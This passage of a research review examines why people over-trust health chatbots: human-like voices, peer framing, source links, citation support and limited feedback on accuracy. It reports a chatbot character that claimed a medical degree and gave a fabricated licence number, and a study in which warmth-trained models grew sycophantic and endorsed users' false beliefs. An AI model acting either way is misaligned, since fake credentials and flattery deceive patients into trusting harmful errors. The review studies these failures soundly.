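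The experiment offers little support for the idea that human-like cues work by lowering perceived risk. The voice had no effect on risk ratings or on whether people said they would check the answer elsewhere, and the use of "I" lowered risk ratings only for medication. This was a weak test, however, because participants rated how risky it would be "if the system got this information wrong". Someone could answer "extremely risky" about a drug dose and still feel certain that a friendly chatbot had got it right. The third explanation is mainly about that certainty, which the question didn't measure. People's stated intention to check is also a poor guide to what they do, and some evidence suggests that a chatbot's persona can influence how often people open the pages it cites.

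### When a warmer voice does not change decisions

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, looked at decisions as well as ratings. Their 81 participants read short descriptions of patients with various symptoms, chose the most likely of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. They then heard an AI recommendation that either confirmed or contradicted their choice, and decided again. Each participant judged eight cases, hearing four recommendations in a human-like voice with audible breaths and hesitations, and four in a flat, lower-pitched synthetic voice. The words were the same in both voices.

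Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them, and in 1.2% when it agreed with them. Which voice they heard had no detectable effect on how often they changed it, how confident they were or how long they took. Yet they rated the human-like voice as warmer, more natural and more trustworthy. Competence was the only quality on which the two voices did not differ, which fits Liao and Sundar's finding that a conversational style did not make an assistant seem more accurate.

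This is good evidence that people can find a voice more trustworthy without being more influenced by what it says. The evidence is stronger for confidence than for changes of diagnosis. Confidence shifted by about one point on a seven-point scale when the AI agreed with participants rather than disagreed, and the estimated difference between the voices was only 0.05 points (95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.24). For changes of diagnosis, the interval was very wide because almost nobody switched after the AI had agreed with them, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Participants also rated both voices as fairly artificial, and a more convincing human voice might have more influence. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which the quality of a synthetic voice influenced people's choices even though the options stayed the same.

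Whether the AI agreed with people mattered much more than how it sounded. Agreement raised their confidence from 4.46 to 5.42, while disagreement lowered it only from 4.42 to 4.34. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what a person already believes.

The figure for disagreement averages two groups whose confidence moved in opposite directions. Participants who kept their diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident in it, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. The participants who lost the most confidence in their first diagnosis after the AI disagreed were probably among those who switched, and the average does not include that loss. The imbalance between agreement and disagreement is therefore probably smaller than it looks.

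The experiment did not measure overreliance, because the researchers had no medical training and did not designate any diagnosis as correct. Participants were mostly under 35 and judged invented patients. People worried about their own symptoms might be less willing to change a first guess, or more easily swayed by a reassuring voice.

### A peer or the health department

A chatbot can also seem human by speaking as a particular kind of person. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) studied this with 61 community health workers, known as ASHAs, in rural Rajasthan, India. India has nearly a million ASHAs, who are typically women with a high-school education supporting mothers and newborns in their own communities. They often have limited training and slow access to expert advice. An ASHA who follows a chatbot's mistaken advice may pass it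 on to a family that trusts her.

The workers compared four chatbot interfaces designed for WhatsApp, which gave the same health content in different ways:

| Version | How it presented advice |
| --- | --- |
| Neutral | Without reference to what others do or approve |
| Common practice | As what other ASHAs often do |
| Peer story | Through first-person stories from other ASHAs |
| Health department | In the formal voice of the health department |

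The workers liked the peer-story version best and the version in the health department's voice least. But when the researchers tested whether workers would trust correct and incorrect advice, they often trusted wrong advice from the peer-story version. The health department version reduced this overreliance because its bureaucratic tone led workers to pause, compare the advice with other sources, and resist it when something seemed inconsistent.

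Wadhwa and colleagues also varied how clear-cut the situations were. Some had an answer in the official protocol. In others, the guidance clashed with local realities, as when a family resists a referral. In these harder cases, the peer stories increased overreliance further, while the official voice made workers better at telling correct advice from incorrect. Liao and Sundar's experiment could not have detected such an improvement.

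Surprisingly, the official voice produced less obedience, perhaps partly because ASHAs already work with government protocols and answer to supervisors. When a chatbot speaks for the health department, they have protocols to compare its advice with and a professional reason to do so. A member of the public asking about a rash has neither, and might accept official-sounding advice without further thought. The result for peer stories seems more likely to carry over to the public, since many people easily identify with someone who has been in their position. But the peer in these stories was a fellow health worker, so the stories may have persuaded ASHAs partly because they seemed to contain relevant experience.

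A developer who chose whichever of these versions users preferred would have picked the one that encouraged the most overreliance. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest varying the framing, with more official language where mistakes are likely or serious. The chatbot would have to identify those situations, which is difficult if it cannot detect its own errors.

### False credentials

Some chatbots have presented themselves as qualified professionals. In 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose service lets users talk with invented characters. The state's investigators found a character named "Emilie" that claimed to have a medical degree, seven years of clinical experience and an active Pennsylvania medical licence, according to ICT&health's *The psychology of trust in health chatbots*. The chatbot also gave a fabricated licence number while offering medical advice.

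Unlike a friendly tone, a credential is a direct claim about ability. Gretchen Chapman, who studies decision-making at Carnegie Mellon University, told ICT&health that trust in expertise often depends on mental shortcuts instead of careful checking. Patients seldom ask to see a doctor's degree, which is sensible in a clinic because the clinic and the licensing authority have already checked it. The shortcut fails with a chatbot that can generate a licence number as easily as any other text.

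Wadhwa and colleagues cite an experiment by Kollerup and colleagues in which short texts about an AI dermatologist's ability and integrity changed how much people said they trusted it, although the medical information stayed the same. A human-like style probably also makes a false credential more believable. A claim to have spent seven years in practice is more plausible from a character with a name and a manner of speaking than from a search box. No experiment described here has tested a false credential combined with a human-like style, and the investigators' findings concern what the chatbot wrote, not how many of its users believed it.

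Users can easily expose a fabricated credential by looking up the licence number in the state's public register, but they have no similar way to check whether a sympathetic phrase is sincere.

### Human sources and unwelcome familiarity

People still tend to trust humans more than chatbots, however human the chatbot seems. In an experiment on sunscreen information with 1,059 participants, they trusted a human scientist more than a chatbot. Another experiment, with 1,502 US adults, compared health advice from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" and ChatGPT. Participants found the human nurse more credible (Dolan, 2026, *People trust human nurses more than AI*).

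These results are evidence against the claim that people trust machines more than humans because machines seem objective, at least in health. They count less strongly against the claim that human-like style raises trust. If people trust a chatbot less because it lacks human judgement, a style that makes it seem less mechanical could increase their trust while still leaving it below their trust in a real nurse. The experiments compare kinds of source, whereas Liao and Sundar compared two styles of the same source, so the results of one can't answer the question tested by the other.

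The nurse experiment suggests that style may have a fairly small influence. The advice itself often mattered more than who gave it, and people judged both humans and machines partly by whether the recommendation matched their intuitions. People may therefore believe a plausible error even without a friendly tone. Liao and Sundar's ginger claim was far less plausible. Liao called some of the planted misinformation "ridiculous", yet participants still found it more credible when it came from the conversational version.

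Human-like style can also reduce trust. Healthcare in Europe describes a study of a chatbot that Britain's National Health Service used to arrange screening appointments. Many patients found follow-up messages within 24 hours intrusive, and they described phrases such as "Let's book you in" as aggressive. They also worried about impersonation and the blurred line between human and AI. Doris Dippold, one of the researchers, said that human-like features can build rapport but undermine trust when they clash with patients' expectations of transparency.

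In Mayer and colleagues' terms, these patients may have seen signs of benevolence in the chatbot but doubted its integrity. People have to notice that something is wrong before they doubt it in this way, which may be why the doubt arose with a service that contacted people uninvited. Someone who chooses to open a chatbot and ask about a symptom may find the same phrasing helpful.

A system's performance can also change the effect of its style. *Believing Anthropomorphism* describes an earlier experiment by Torre and colleagues in which participants invested money through a system with a synthetic voice. They invested more when it had a standard southern British accent than when it had a regional one such as Liverpool's, but only if the system gave them good returns. Users of a health chatbot rarely get such clear feedback, so a pleasant manner may influence them for longer.

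### Warmth and the accuracy of answers

Expressions of sympathy are probably the cue that matters most to people who are ill or frightened. *Does empathetic artificial intelligence influence users' intention to accept health misinformation?* (2026) raises the concern that empathetic chatbots may improve the experience of a health consultation but also help misinformation spread. In a question-answering experiment, people agreed more with a warm chatbot's wrong answers than with a neutral chatbot's.

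Most experiments on style show participants the same claims in a friendly or a plain version, so any difference in trust must come from the style. This isolates the effect of style on users, but it doesn't test whether making a chatbot friendlier also changes what it tells them.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) gave five language models further training to make their replies warmer, then compared each with its original version on tasks where a wrong answer could do harm, including medical questions. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user's message expressed sadness. Training the models to be cold had no comparable effect, so the extra training alone did not cause the errors.

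A likely reason is that the models learned from human writing, in which people often soften or withhold unwelcome truths to be kind. Warm chatbots are not necessarily inaccurate. Those models are now old, and a developer can train for accuracy and warmth together. But the warmer models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of ability, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the problem.

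A warmer style can therefore increase the number of wrong answers people accept in two ways, and the two multiply:

wrong answers accepted = wrong answers given × share of them that users accept.

Suppose a chatbot with a neutral style gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and its users accept 40% of those errors, or four. If a warmer style raised acceptance to 50%, they would accept five. If it also doubled the number of wrong answers to 20, they would accept ten. These invented figures show how an experiment that holds the content constant could detect the rise from four to five but miss the further rise to ten.

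The real increase could be larger, because warmer models were especially prone to endorse what the user already believed. In Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' experiment, people almost never changed their minds when the AI agreed with them, and they became more confident. A warm chatbot of this kind would therefore make many of its errors by agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, when users are least likely to question it.

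## How source links raise trust, and when they help users catch errors

Unlike a friendly tone, a source link can help a user find out whether an answer is right, but only if the user opens it and compares the page with the answer. An unopened link can still raise trust because it suggests that the answer has a source anyone could check, and some users may take that as a reason not to check it themselves.

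Links could therefore increase overreliance among users who don't open them, since they may accept more answers of every kind, including wrong ones. Users who open the links and find good pages can reject errors without becoming suspicious of right answers, which could reduce overreliance.

### Trust in unopened links

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five, shown as small numbers after the text. The researchers added these sources after ChatGPT had written each answer, by running the answer through a Google search and attaching the top results. For some participants, they instead attached unrelated pages from other people's questions.

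In a study by Ding and colleagues, average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so a single citation had nearly the full effect. They report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their figures support this only weakly. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less, for a gain of about 0.13. Judging by the published standard errors, a gain that small could easily be chance. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes every result look more certain than it is.

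Participants could check a citation by hovering over its number to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. People who checked more gave lower trust ratings, but they chose whether to check, so doubt may have led them to check. Ding and colleagues favour this explanation, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. Consistent with this, participants who had checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

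Random citations no longer seemed to raise an answer's rating once participants had checked them. Answers with a checked random citation were rated 7.55 on average, slightly below answers with no citations, but the first group was small and the difference was not significant.

A much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), found a smaller effect. Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults the answers that Google's AI search had given to nine set questions. Most of the questions were about public affairs, but one was about how often adults need vaccines and another about whether universal healthcare would be good for people's health. The 785 participants who saw the answers with links trusted them 0.09 points more, on a seven-point scale, than those who saw the same text without links. The increase was larger among people without a college degree.

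Links had no significant effect for the vaccine and healthcare questions when each was analyzed separately. This is weak evidence that links work differently for health questions, because each question supplied only a ninth of the data, and an effect of 0.09 points would be hard to detect with so little data.

Li and Aral also replaced one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust barely changed (by 0.02 points, which could be chance), and they concluded that links raise trust even when they are invalid. But the other links in the answer still worked, and participants would have had to open the altered one to notice anything wrong. The result shows that one bad link can go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that people would trust an answer whose links are all bad.

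One of Google's answers stated that a tetanus booster every 10 years was recommended for people aged 19 to 26, but the article it linked to recommended the booster for a much wider range of ages. A 50-year-old who read only the answer might conclude that they did not need one. Opening the link would have shown them the error.

### Explanations, links and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 308 US adults accepted wrong answers, which neither of the earlier experiments did. Each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without three links. Each participant saw all eight combinations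 once. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Participants could open them but were told not to search the web themselves.

The table shows the share of Theta's answers that participants accepted. The last two columns give d′ and c, calculated from these pooled rates. A higher d′ means participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means they accepted answers more readily.

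| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

When Theta gave only an answer, participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. The researchers also counted any match between Theta's answer and the participant's as acceptance, even if the participant would have given the same answer without help.

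Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10. The 6-point rise was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two effects was. Links are among the few measures researchers have tried that made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones without making them more or less trusting overall. In signal detection terms, links raised d′ by about half a standard deviation and left c almost unchanged.

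The improvement still left participants close to guessing, and it was smaller when the answer already had an explanation. Chatbots usually explain their answers unprompted, so the fairest comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with links. Adding links to an explanation reduced participants' acceptance of Theta's wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%.

The best version for users depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Theta was wrong half the time. At that rate, people who saw only links would get 53 questions in 100 right, compared with 52 for people who saw links and an explanation. If Theta were wrong one time in ten and people accepted answers at the same rates, links alone would give 69 correct answers and the combination would give 74. An explanation alone would give 72. It would beat links alone because people accept more of the right answers when they see an explanation,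 and many more answers would be right.

### What happened when people opened the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one all four times they could. Participants opened a link for about a quarter of the answers that had them. By comparison, half of the participants who had an optional one-click check in Liao and Sundar's experiment used it.

| When Theta was | No links available | Links available but unopened | At least one link opened |
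| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 72.7% correct | 74.8% correct | 81.7% correct |
| Wrong | 19.5% correct | 24.2% correct | 37.0% correct |

People who opened a link did better whether Theta was right or wrong. The pages may not explain all of this advantage, since careful participants were probably more likely to open links and might have done better anyway. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a page that was probably accurate still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. They may have missed the relevant passage, or looked at the page only long enough to see that it was about the right subject.

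Links also seem to have helped a little when nobody opened them. When Theta was wrong, providing links raised the share of correct answers by about 8 percentage points. Just over half of that gain came from cases in which somebody opened a link, and the rest came from cases in which nobody did. The gain from unopened links may be due to chance. Seeing links may also have reminded people that the answer might need checking, or participants who had caught an error through an earlier link may have been more careful afterwards.

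At the same time, links made Theta's answers seem better. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding links raised participants' rating of how well Theta justified it from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. Participants' confidence in their own final answers also rose from 4.92 to 5.43, although 68% of them had accepted the error. Some wrote that an answer without links made them suspicious. From these ratings alone, links would have seemed to make overreliance worse.

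In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. In 11 cases, participants reached the right answer even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these they had checked sources. One participant accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then checked the sources and found that ChatGPT had the board size wrong. Participants in this study opened links 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment, perhaps because a researcher was watching.

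### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Links raised trust in studies by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral, and they reduced overreliance in a study by Kim and colleagues. These results are compatible, because Kim and colleagues found both effects in the same people. Links can raise people's opinion of answers in general and still lead them to reject a particular one.

How much links help also depends on the kind of question. Ding's participants asked whatever they liked and may already have known many of the answers, which would have left them little reason to check. Most of Li and Aral's questions concerned disputed policies, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and no single page could settle them. Kim and colleagues used questions that were hard to answer from memory but easy to answer with a good page. Links should help most with health questions like these.

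The quality of the linked pages matters too, because a link can expose an error only if the page differs from the answer.

| If the answer is wrong and the linked page | A user who opens it |
| --- | --- |
| Contradicts the answer | Can catch the error |
| Covers the topic but not the claim | May mistake the shared topic for support |
| Repeats the error | Will probably become more confident in it |
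| Is missing or irrelevant | May become suspicious, but does not learn the right answer |

Kim and colleagues mainly tested pages that contradicted the error, the most favourable case, so their result shows that links can help users catch errors when the pages are good and users have no other way to check. Links would not help in this way if the chatbot took its error from the linked page. Kim and colleagues also warn that links to poor pages might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

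### A health search in which most people opened nothing

A chatbot's style might reduce errors by encouraging people to open source links. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, tested this with 57 people from the European Union and the United Kingdom. Participants went through a prewritten conversation about coffee and heart health with a chatbot called Coda, whose three replies included one factual error. Each reply linked to two accurate pages, one that looked like a scientific journal and one that looked like a popular article.

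Coda used a friendly style with emojis and jokes for half of the participants, and a scientific style with statistics and technical terms for the rest. Everyone then answered three true-or-false questions, with a small bonus for each correct answer.

Thirty-eight of the 57 participants (66.7%) opened no link. Degachi and colleagues report that people with the friendly version used the source pages more often, which would mean a warm style need not discourage checking. They had expected this result because they thought a scientific style would sound more certain and give people less reason to check.

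The evidence for the difference is fragile. Four participants loaded source pages more than 20 times each, accounting for at least two fifths of all page loads in the experiment. If most of them were in the friendly group by chance, that could explain much of the effect. The count also rose whenever someone returned to the same page from the chat, so it partly measures how people moved between the two. When Degachi and colleagues counted how many different links each person opened, the style alone had no significant effect.

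The statistical model is another reason for caution. It estimated the effect of the scientific style as −71.2 on a logarithmic scale, which would mean that the style divided the number of page loads by about 10³¹ for one group of participants. Other very large coefficients, such as 82.0 and 85.6, cancel this out for the remaining participants. Coefficients this large usually mean that a model has too many terms for its data, and this one had 18 terms for 57 people, most of whom had no page loads. The method also assumes that counts vary much less between people than these did, which makes its results look more certain than they are. The friendly style may encourage people to use sources, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

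The two groups did not differ detectably in their trust in Coda, how often they agreed with it or how many questions they got right. This is weak evidence that style makes no difference, because only one of the three replies contained an error. Each person had one chance to show overreliance, which means fewer than 30 chances in each group if the groups were about equal in size.

Participants' comments may be more informative than the comparison. One participant was satisfied because Coda had "pasted source links", but admitted not checking them. Another never opened links, saying that the purpose of a chatbot was to have the information in one place and that someone who wanted web pages could use Google. Some found it awkward to switch between browser tabs during the study, so the experiment may have discouraged a few of them from opening links.

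Checking sources may also fail to help because people have to apply what they read. One participant had seen Coda's incorrect claim that more than 600 mg of caffeine raises the risk of heart disease, and reasoned that 500 mg was close enough to count as risky, which happened to be the correct answer. Others read correct information and drew the wrong conclusion. Degachi and colleagues suggest that the need to apply information may be why opening sources did not improve accuracy as it had in Kim and colleagues' simpler task.

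### Whether the linked pages support the answer

Researchers supplied the links in the experiments described so far, but ordinary users depend on whatever links the chatbot gives them. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on tracing the sources of AI health information, separates three things a user needs to know about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation.

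Early chatbots generated references in the same way as any other text, and many of the cited articles did not exist. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warns that such references create a false sense of legitimacy and mislead patients who try to check. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which 47% of ChatGPT's citations were false.

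Web search has largely solved the problem of broken links, at least for ChatGPT. In January 2026, Jacques and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro 100 common health questions and told it to include sources with links. They had to discard only three of the 618 links it returned because the pages would not open.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, developed SourceCheckup to measure how often linked pages fail to support what a chatbot wrote. The system puts a medical question to a language model and splits the answer into separate statements. A second language model then judges whether the cited sources support each one. An early version of the work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors on 88% of these judgements. According to Stanford's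 AI institute, HAI, this was more often than the doctors agreed with each other. The early version covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources.

Jacques and colleagues summarise the published result as showing that between 50% and 90% of answers lack full support from their own sources. This is a strict standard, because one unsupported statement makes the whole answer fail. Suppose an answer contains ten statements, each with a 93% chance of being supported. The chance that all ten are supported is 0.93¹⁰, or 48%, so about half of such answers would fail even though nearly all of their statements were supported. The judging model's mistakes accumulate in the same way, so if it occasionally marks a supported statement as unsupported, many fully supported answers will fail.

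A statement that the linked page does not support may still be true, because the model may have added a correct detail from its training. But the user can check that detail no more easily than one with no link. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that even models that retrieved web pages before answering and gave working links did not always produce fully supported answers.

The models in the early version date from 2024 or before. Current chatbots probably do better, but these figures cannot show by how much. The Jacques audit is more recent, but it examined what kinds of pages ChatGPT linked to, not whether they supported its answers.

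People who check by hand whether sources support a chatbot's answers often include a category for partial support. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* uses it for sources that back only the broader topic or only some of the claims. Partial support is probably the hardest fault for a patient to notice, because a page about the right cancer from a respected hospital looks like confirmation to someone who does not search it for the exact claim. Web pages also change, so a page that supported the answer when the chatbot retrieved it may no longer do so when a user opens it.

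### What kind of page the user reaches

In the Jacques audit, researchers classed 75.7% of ChatGPT's 615 working links as established institutional sources.

| Type of source | Share of links |
| --- | --- |
| Medical institutions | 30.6% |
| Government | 19.3% |
| Commercial health information | 12.4% |
| Websites of professionals and practices | 11.9% |
| Encyclopedias | 10.7% |
| Professional associations | 8.6% |
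| Peer-reviewed journals | 5.7% |
| News and other media | 0.8% |

The institutional total includes Wikipedia, the most common source at 10.7% of links, just ahead of two large American hospital groups, the Mayo Clinic (9.9%) and the Cleveland Clinic (9.8%). Without encyclopedias, the institutional share would be 65%. Jacques and colleagues explicitly asked ChatGPT for sources, so the links it gives when nobody asks may be different.

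A user who opened one of these links would usually reach a reputable organisation's page, but would often have trouble tracing the information further. About 61% of the pages listed no references, 65% named no author and 70% had no statement that a medical professional had reviewed them. Two fifths either dated from before 2020 or gave no date. Medical institutions' pages were among the least likely to list references (13%), while every encyclopedia page did. Trusting a hospital is often reasonable, and it is a better basis for trust than a chatbot's tone, but a reader of the hospital's page still mostly has to rely on a judgement about the source.

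Links can be much less reliable when companies have products to sell on the subject. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* examined 540 answers from Microsoft's Copilot about 30 dietary supplements and six diseases. Of the 3,081 links, 72.7% led to what the researchers called unverified sources, including blogs, shopping sites and social media. The remaining 27.3% included food and drug manufacturers' websites, so the share of independent sources was even lower.

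The two audits used different chatbots, questions and categories, so the contrast does not show that ChatGPT chooses better sources than Copilot. The subject of the questions may explain much of the difference. Hospitals and governments publish many pages about common symptoms, but far fewer about whether a particular supplement helps with a particular disease, and companies that sell supplements have a strong incentive to publish their own. Someone who doubts a chatbot's claim about a supplement and opens the link may therefore find a shop that makes the same claim. If the claim is wrong, that user could end up more confident in the error than someone who never checked.

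## How accurate answers build trust that users cannot test

Someone who has used a chatbot for months has seen many of its answers, which are better evidence of its accuracy than its tone or its links. If those answers were right, it makes sense to trust the next one more. But users can learn from past answers only if they find out which were right, and with health questions they seldom do.

### How much a good record should count

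Suppose a user asks 20 health questions, later learns the truth about every one, and finds that the chatbot made no errors. If the chatbot gets a proportion *p* of such questions wrong, the chance of 20 right answers in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 14%:

(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

Twenty correct answers in a row cannot rule out an error rate of 14%, or about one wrong answer in seven. Statisticians call 14% the 95% upper bound because, if the true error rate were any higher, a chatbot would get all 20 answers right less than one time in twenty. The true rate may well be far lower.

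| Right answers in a row, all confirmed | The error rate could still be about |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A short run of correct answers also does little to distinguish a very good chatbot from a fairly good one. A chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time will answer 20 questions in a row correctly 82% of the time, and one that is wrong 5% of the time will do so 36% of the time. Trust should therefore grow slowly, and few people ask enough health questions to justify great confidence from experience alone.

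The calculation also assumes that the next question resembles the earlier ones. Twenty good answers about colds and vaccines are weak evidence about a rare drug interaction.

### Errors that nobody notices

Hardly anyone learns the truth about every answer. Suppose a chatbot gives a user 200 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and the user notices two of the errors. The chatbot seems 99% accurate when it is 95% accurate. In general:

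error rate the user sees = true error rate × share of errors the user notices

Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 200 answers are wrong (5%) and the user notices two of those errors (20%). The user then sees an error rate of 1%, and can't tell whether the chatbot makes few errors or makes errors that are hard to spot. If the developer fixed only the two errors the user had noticed, the chatbot would seem perfect while still getting 4% of its answers wrong.

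Users tend to discover a chatbot's error sooner when it wrongly tells them to seek care than when it wrongly tells them to stay at home, because seeking care usually leads to a check on the advice. If a chatbot says that a harmless mole needs urgent attention, a doctor will probably correct the mistake within weeks, but a user who is told that a dangerous mole is harmless has no appointment at which to find out. The most harmful errors may therefore be among the last that users discover, and by then they may blame the illness rather than the chatbot's answer.

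People who have not noticed an error in a long time may check less, which makes them less likely to notice the next one.

Users can make the opposite mistake and count right answers as errors. If the user with 200 answers noticed two real errors, missed the other eight, and wrongly rejected eight right answers, they would correctly conclude that the chatbot was 95% accurate. Their overall trust would match its accuracy, but they would have misjudged 16 individual answers.

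### Judging an answer by how it reads

Without feedback, users can judge an answer only by the answer itself. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how well users do this. The researchers collected 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, a language model now many generations old, answer them. Four physicians rated GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

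Three groups, each of about 100 people, read a random selection of GPT-3's answers and the HealthTap doctors' answers. The first group tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written each one. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

The second group rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

| | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy | Doctors |
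| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of ratings that called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness, out of 5 | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Willingness to follow the advice, out of 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants rated low-accuracy answers about as highly as doctors' answers, and the small differences could be due to chance. But they rated high-accuracy answers slightly above low-accuracy ones. If calling an answer valid counts as accepting it, the pooled figures for GPT-3 give a d′ (sensitivity) of about 0.5 and a c (response bias) of about −1.4. Participants had some sense of which answers were better, but they accepted nearly all of them.

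The comparison with doctors is less alarming than it appears. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which may have lowered the other ratings they gave those answers. The low-accuracy group also included answers that most of the physicians had rated as "maybe" accurate, so not all the answers in that group were wrong.

The physicians' ratings may have been biased too. Shekar and colleagues also had three of the original physicians rate the doctors' answers. These three knew which answers came from AI, and they scored those significantly lower than the doctors' answers. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, saw no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been about as good as the doctors' answers. It is more certain that people without medical training barely distinguished answers physicians approved from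 those physicians doubted.

The third group saw answers labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who wrote them. The "doctor" label made high-accuracy AI answers seem more trustworthy, but it had no detectable effect on low-accuracy ones.

### Longer explanations

GPT-3's answers in that study were about as long as the doctors', so length cannot explain the ratings. But differences in length do affect people's confidence in answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and the questions came from exams and trivia quizzes.

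In one set of experiments, researchers varied the length of the explanation. The shortest replies, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". The longest were typically between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. Participants were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer.

The researchers tested whether the extra text also helped participants judge the answers. They calculated how often a participant gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word replies. The longer text made both right and wrong answers more convincing, much as explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

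When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, they scored about 0.6. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which users do not normally see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

Participants' confidence dropped when a reply began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the cases in which a reply's wording happened to match the model's internal probabilities, to simulate a chatbot whose wording always did. In those cases, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy.

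However, participants' final answers did not become more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A person can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. Someone with a worrying symptom is in a similar position, but they can ask a doctor.

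### Advice that fits what people already believe

Users can also compare an answer with their own expectations. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) measured how much this matters in the experiment described earlier, which compared a human nurse with an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT. Each participant read about one person trying to lower their cholesterol and another with chest discomfort.

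Half of the participants saw intuitive advice, such as cutting saturated fat or going to the emergency room. The other half saw advice that was also accurate but went against common expectations, such as treating the chest discomfort as acid reflux because the details of the case made a heart attack unlikely.

| | Credibility of the advice, out of 5 | Whether the person should follow it, out of 4 |
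| --- | --- | --- |
| From a human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| From ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| From an AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| Intuitive | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Counterintuitive | 3.12 | 3.12 |

Whether advice was intuitive affected credibility about as much as the source did. It mattered more for ratings of whether the person should follow the advice. On those ratings, intuitive and counterintuitive advice differed by 0.28 points, about twice the difference between the human nurse and either AI. The difference between intuitive and counterintuitive advice was 0.41 points for chest discomfort and 0.16 for cholesterol.

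The experiment may even have exaggerated the influence of the source, because Landrum and colleagues excluded anyone who could not say where the advice had come from. But they used only one pair of messages for each case, so something else about those messages may have made the counterintuitive ones less convincing.

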